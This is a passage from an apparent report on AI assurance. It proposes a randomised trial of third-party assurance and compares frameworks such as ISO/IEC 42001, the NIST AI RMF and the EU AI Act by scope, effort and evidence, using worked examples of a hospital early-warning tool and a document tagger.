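Kim and colleagues say that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years. Before that, several teams of assessors should take the cheaper step of separately applying the framework to the same system and comparing their ratings. If one team rated the housing tool's monitoring "lagging" and another rated it "industry-leading", it would be too early to test whether the ratings improve anything.

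If the ratings were consistent, researchers could recruit public agencies that were each planning a similar AI tool and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would develop their tools as usual. The second would receive third-party assurance from the planning stage onwards, with follow-up visits. The third would get as many hours of expert help as the second, but would spend them on extra testing and repairs. Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether any improvement came from the assurance itself or from the additional time and attention, in which case hiring another engineer might have helped as much.

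A year after the planned launch, a separate team that did not know which group each agency was in would measure the results. For housing agencies, it could check how many families in urgent need had received help promptly, and whether this differed between groups of applicants. The team should include agencies that had abandoned their tools, because stopping bad projects is a main purpose of assurance and a study of only the tools in use would miss it. Measuring the service families received would also show whether assessors had stopped good projects.

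The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of agencies would end the year with a serious fault in how they ranked applicants without assurance, and 20% would with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 agencies in each of the three groups, or 240 in total. At 50 to 100 hours for each agency in the two groups that received help, helping them would take 8,000 to 16,000 hours. If assurance reduced the figure only to 30%, each group would need about 350 agencies, and a single country may not have that many.

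Recruitment would be difficult if most organisations are as reluctant as the car company's lawyer expects, and those that volunteered might already be unusually careful. A government could offer free assurance to every agency that took part and randomly choose which ones wait a year for it. It could also make participation a condition of funding for new AI tools. Such trials are possible even when those being assessed have something to hide. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment in India that examined whether third-party auditors reported pollution truthfully and how the polluting firms responded.

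## How the main frameworks compare in scope and practicality

A randomised study of assurance would take years, so an organisation that wants to use an AI tool now has to choose a framework without that evidence. The choice depends first on what needs assuring. A hospital might want to know whether a supplier manages its AI work competently, or whether a particular tool is safe on the hospital's wards. A competent supplier can still sell a tool that doesn't suit the hospital, but few frameworks cover both questions in depth.

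### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can set one up.

The organisation first decides which of its activities to cover. Its leaders adopt a policy and assign responsibilities, and staff assess the risks and how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. They choose controls to deal with the risks, then check them against the 38 listed in the standard's Annex A to make sure they haven't overlooked any. The listed controls cover areas such as data quality, the information that users receive and incident reporting. The organisation records the controls it needs in a "statement of applicability", with its reasons for including some and leaving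 out others. It later audits its own work, managers review the results, and staff correct any problems.

An outside certification body can then check whether the management system meets the requirements. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Since 2025 another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the bodies that carry out these audits. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have all obtained certificates, so at least large companies can use the standard.

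The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI within the scope it chose. It doesn't show that any particular product is safe, accurate or fair. The supplier of the hospital's early-warning tool might hold a certificate that covers only the office where it develops billing software, so the hospital should check the certificate's scope before relying on it.

### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, published in January 2023, is free and voluntary, and has four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies, culture and lines of responsibility. "Map" means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. "Measure" covers testing and tracking the risks, and "Manage" means deciding which risks to deal with and how.

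The functions divide into 72 outcomes. One is that the organisation understands and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI. Another is that somebody decides, based on the analysis, whether development or deployment should go ahead. An assurance case would argue for this kind of conclusion, but the framework doesn't prescribe a form for the reasoning. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate and which outcomes to pursue. A separate playbook suggests actions for each outcome.

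NIST adapts the framework to particular settings through "profiles". Its 2024 profile for generative AI covers 12 risks, including invented answers and easier access to information about weapons. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which is linked to its separate Cybersecurity Framework.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is due for replacement. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the last of these would affect assurance most directly, because a whole category under "govern" concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that handles AI risks. When comparing frameworks, Ward and colleagues also match needs such as "inclusive" and "non-discriminatory" to "govern" and to NIST's treatment of harmful bias. A revision could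 drop the terms and keep the checks for bias, but organisations that use the framework to assess fairness should compare the old and new texts.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December. "SI" stands for super intelligence, but the elements are still govern, map, measure and manage. An agency with a simple ranking tool can keep using version 1.0 until NIST finishes the new one.

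### The UK introduction

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* is written for organisations new to the subject. It describes techniques for checking a system against the government's five principles for AI, which range from safety to redress. The techniques include impact assessments, bias audits, compliance audits and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification. It ends with general advice to train staff, review internal governance and watch for new guidance from regulators. Following this advice would leave an organisation better prepared to assure a system, but the assurance itself would still need to be done.

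techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2024) gives more practical help with the same five principles, listing tools and standards for each. For safety, security and robustness, it lists standards on neural networks, information security and data quality. It also describes how the technology company Kainos ran workshops on ethics and harm for a British defence programme. Guided by a data ethicist, project teams worked out a system's possible benefits and harms, including what might happen if people used it outside the setting its designers had in mind. The findings informed the plans for testing, and the teams returned to them at later stages. Kainos could use the same kind of workshop on many projects, even though each had its own harms.

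### The US defence framework

The framework that Kapusta and colleagues published in April 2025 is meant to help teams developing AI for the US Department of Defense get systems into service faster without overlooking serious risks. They attribute some of the delay and danger to offices that work separately. A security team may probe the ordinary software without checking whether slightly altered input could make the model produce wrong outputs. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that such input could make the robot move dangerously. Separate reviews also lead developers to repeat tests and write several versions of the same report.

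Every system has the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its life cycle. Developers first prepare for assurance in eight steps. They describe the need and the system, break the top-level claim into smaller ones, decide what evidence each requires, and write an assurance plan. They then establish assurance in seven steps, by assessing the system, fixing problems, checking the fixes, and submitting the assurance case for acceptance. Once the system is in service, ten continuing activities maintain assurance, including monitoring, controlling changes, and reassessing the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

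Under Kapusta and colleagues' framework, developers can rearrange the safety, cybersecurity and ethics documents they already produce as evidence in the assurance case, which could save a lot of work. But Kapusta and colleagues don't prescribe methods for assessing risk or specify who should do each job, and they acknowledge that the process needs more detail before programmes can apply it. They report no trial, and leave templates, examples and a possible database of common AI hazards to future work.

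### The national security framework

When a security agency buys an AI system, the supplier often holds much of the evidence about it. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) presents a framework for this situation, designed at the Alan Turing Institute. Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

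Ideally, the supplier and the agency fill in a "system card" together. Its six parts cover summary information, the system's mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for monitoring and review. The blank form is about eight pages long. Agency staff with technical, legal and ethical skills then judge the evidence, and the contract can require the supplier to disclose more.

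Powell and Oswald call the completed card an assurance case, but the card only partly requires an argument. Suppliers must justify their choice of performance measures and explain how their evidence on ethics supports each goal. The card doesn't connect its six parts in a single argument, so reviewers must judge for themselves whether good performance makes up for, say, doubts about where the data came from. Powell and Oswald illustrated the framework with hypothetical cases and recommended that suppliers and agencies try it on real ones.

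### The human rights framework

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed the *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* to the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, while it was preparing for a treaty on AI. A project team first answers questions about its system and the setting. Simple rules turn the answers into a report that lists risk factors and a provisional risk level, which helps the team decide how much further work to do. The team then identifies the people the system could affect and decides how to involve them. The team and these people assess the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and plan how to reduce any harm. Finally, the team builds an assurance case by setting goals, acting on them and collecting evidence of what it did.

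This process involves affected people more than most, but it is long. The form for the opening questions fills about 130 pages, even though the process is meant to keep effort proportionate. Leslie and colleagues thought a single digital platform would be the best way to deliver the framework, and one that displayed only the relevant questions would make it much more manageable.

The Council of Europe adopted its treaty in 2024, and its committee on AI adopted an official method called HUDERIA that November. HUDERIA keeps the proposal's early risk analysis, involvement of affected people and impact assessment, but replaces the assurance case at the end with a plan for reducing harm. A team that follows HUDERIA therefore doesn't have to write an explicit argument.

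### The frameworks side by side

The table compares these six frameworks with the BIG argument, the framework of Kim and colleagues, and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| Framework | What it covers | Life-cycle stages | Explicit argument required | How effort scales | Who assesses | Detail of instructions | Trial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | All those within the chosen scope | No, only reasons for including or omitting controls | With the organisation's own risk assessment | Its staff, and a certification body if it wants a certificate | Firm requirements and 38 listed controls; no pass marks for a system | None in the standard |
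| NIST framework 1.0 | An organisation's handling of AI risks | All | No | With the organisation's tolerance for risk | Its staff, with independent assessors as an option | 72 outcomes, with optional suggestions | None; NIST left evaluation for later |
| UK introduction | Techniques for assuring any AI system | All, in outline | No | No set rule | Its staff or outsiders | General advice | None |
| US defence framework | A system's effectiveness and risks | Development to operation | Yes | Developers tailor the work to the system and its setting | Stakeholders whom the assurance plan names | 25 steps and activities; no set methods | None |
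| National security framework | A bought-in system's fitness for its mission | Supply chain to use and review | In part | Agencies adapt the evidence to the use | The agency, with evidence from the supplier | Eight-page form; guidance on evidence still to come | Hypothetical cases |
| Human rights framework | Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Design to deployment and monitoring | Yes | Opening questions give a provisional risk level | The project team, with affected people | Long, detailed forms | A sample risk report |
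| BIG argument | A system's safety and ethical acceptability | Mainly up to deployment | Yes | In proportion to risk, with no fixed scale | Developers write the case; no set reviewer | Detailed for models with a specific purpose; early for general-purpose models | Examples from separate systems |
| Framework of Kim and colleagues | How people built a system, and its outcomes | All, from the decision to build | No | Much the same for every system | A third party | Interview questions, rating table and report template | Interviews about two real systems; six expert opinions |
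| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A system's compliance with legal duties | Before sale, then monitoring in use | No, but detailed documentation | By legal tier | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems | Binding duties, with much of the technical detail left to standards | None yet, as the duties start in December 2027 |

None of the nine frameworks comes with evidence that using it makes AI systems safer or fairer. Those that require a full argument are also hard to use in practice, because they leave developers to choose their own methods, ask them to fill in very long forms, or lack a complete example to copy. A manager with a month available could make more progress with ISO/IEC 42001 or the interview questions of Kim and colleagues, although neither would produce an argument that a particular system is safe enough.

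### Whether standard controls fail

In its article for techUK, Synoptix objects to standard controls in approaches including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the UK introduction and the EU AI Act.

The four approaches are more flexible than a checklist. Organisations using ISO/IEC 42001 can leave out controls that don't apply and add others. NIST lists outcomes and lets organisations choose how to reach them. The UK's introduction to AI assurance has no set of controls. The EU AI Act imposes fixed duties, but one of them is to find and reduce the risks specific to the system. A company in a hurry might still treat any of these as a checklist, but that would be a misuse.

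A better version of the criticism is that an organisation can meet all the requirements without anyone explaining why a particular system is safe enough. An auditor could rightly certify the supplier of the hospital's early-warning tool under ISO/IEC 42001 because the supplier had documented its data requirements, tested the tool on past records and given the hospital clear instructions. But nobody could tell from the certificate, or from the completed checklist, that the night-shift readings reach the tool hours late.

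Standard controls can work, since civil aviation has done well with a standard that leaves the safety argument implicit. But AI has no standard as mature as aviation's, so standard controls seem an insufficient basis for a high-stakes decision about AI. There is very little evidence for the stronger conclusion that explicit arguments would produce safer systems.

### What standards do better

One advantage of standards is that they make systems easier to compare. An agency choosing between three suppliers can compare their results on the same test, whereas three separately written assurance cases may have different claims, assumptions and kinds of evidence. Powell and Oswald found that argument-based cases put more pressure on suppliers to support their claims, but make systems hard to compare because each case is structured differently. They add that a small set of standard tests lets experts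 spend more effort checking whether each test is sound.

This works best for properties that testers can express as a number. Fairness is harder to standardise, and several of Powell and Oswald's interviewees worried about relying too much on technical scores. Shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement, because two suppliers might both describe their models as "robust" after testing completely different things. Ward and colleagues compared assurance frameworks and found that many definitions were inconsistent with each other or with established usage, and that some terms had no definition.

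Standards are also easier to teach. Someone can learn the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 on a course and apply them at one company after another. Reviewing an assurance case for a clinical tool requires people who understand machine learning, hospital wards and the law, and who can notice what the author has left out. Powell and Oswald's interviewees said that this mix of skills was scarce, and that review boards might not have the capacity to examine every system. A method that requires scarce experts may work well for a few important systems and leave the rest without proper assurance.

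Standards are cheaper because the same audit can serve many customers. Suppose a certification audit takes 20 working days and the supplier has 100 customers. If each customer spent five days reviewing a separate assurance case, the total would be 500 days. If each relied on the certificate for what it covers and spent two days checking the tool in its own setting, the total would be 220 days, including the audit. These figures are invented because nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of costs. Lower costs matter most to small suppliers. Some of Powell and Oswald's interviewees feared that demanding assurance would favour large companies and keep start-ups out of the market.

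A certificate also gives a clear answer to buyers who cannot judge an argument, but that answer may be clearer than the evidence justifies. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can become a rubber stamp, and report that the danger of false confidence has put some national security decision-makers off the word "assurance".

### Using standards as evidence

An organisation can combine controls with arguments. Powell and Oswald propose that agencies approve a limited set of tests, audits and standards, explain when each is suitable, and publish example assurance cases. Suppliers would have some freedom to choose evidence that fits their system, and reviewers wouldn't face an unfamiliar method every time. Kapusta and colleagues similarly want developers to use the results of existing processes as evidence.

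How strongly a certificate supports a claim depends on what the claim is. Powell and Oswald accept compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence that a supplier has considered AI security. This is reasonable if the claim is about how the supplier manages its work, but compliance would be weak evidence that the system can withstand an attack. A report from people who had tried to attack the system would be much better evidence of that.

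The hospital's safety case might claim that the supplier will always give notice before changing the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of suppliers that reliably give notice have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and 60% of other suppliers do too. The certificate is then 1.5 times as likely for a reliable supplier, so it would raise the hospital's confidence in the claim from 50% to only 60%.

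The hospital could also ask for records of the supplier's last five model changes. If the supplier had given notice every time, that would be much stronger evidence, because a supplier that gave notice only half the time would have about a 3% chance of doing so for all five. The certificate still helps, since a supplier with a working management system is more likely to have kept records that the hospital can check.

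### A document tagger, a clinical tool and a frontier model

A firm with 12 employees wants to use AI to tag its invoices and contracts. A wrong tag may waste a few minutes of someone's time, and the EU AI Act would probably impose no duties on such a tool. The UK introduction would help the firm understand its options, and the first questions in Kim and colleagues' framework would help it check whether staff actually need the tool. The firm could then check the tags on 300 documents by hand. If 12 were wrong, the error rate would probably be between 2% and 7%, and a manager could write a page explaining why that rate was acceptable and who would correct the mistakes.

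Anything more would be hard to justify. Certification would make sense only if the firm's customers asked for it, and the opening form of the human rights framework could take longer to complete than the tagging project. More assurance would be justified if the firm started using the software to tag job applications as strong or weak. That would be a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and it would affect applicants who have no say in the firm's decision.

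An explicit argument is worth the effort for the hospital's early-warning tool, because patients may die if the tool misses them and its safety depends on how these particular wards work. Of the nine frameworks, the BIG argument suits the tool best. It would connect the model's test results to the work of the nurses and the review team, and prompt the hospital to consider whether patients with sparse records bear more of the risk. Because the BIG argument gives less help after deployment, the hospital could use the ten maintenance activities from the US defence framework. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 could support the claims about how the supplier manages data and changes. Medical device law would apply whichever framework the hospital chose.

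The hospital would need experts to write and review the case. If it couldn't afford them, several hospitals could share the parts about the tool itself, and each could write its own section on staffing, night shifts and the timing of readings. This would keep some of the savings of a standard without assuming that all wards work the same way.

Most of the frameworks fit frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) badly. The US defence framework's top-level claim concerns intended outcomes within a defined scope, but people use a frontier model for thousands of purposes that its developer never specified. ISO/IEC 42001 can cover how the developer manages its work, and NIST's profile for generative AI can help it look for risks, but neither sets a level of danger at which the developer must stop. The developer would do better to write separate arguments about particular dangers,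 as the BIG argument proposes for general-purpose models, and pay for outside auditors with enough access to test them. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would also apply if the developer offered the model in the EU.

Even a good argument about those dangers would not cover most of the model's uses. An organisation that built a product on the model would have to assure that product separately, usually without seeing the training data or much of the developer's evidence. The system card for national security suppliers would help, even outside national security, because its supply chain section would show the organisation how much it was accepting without verification.
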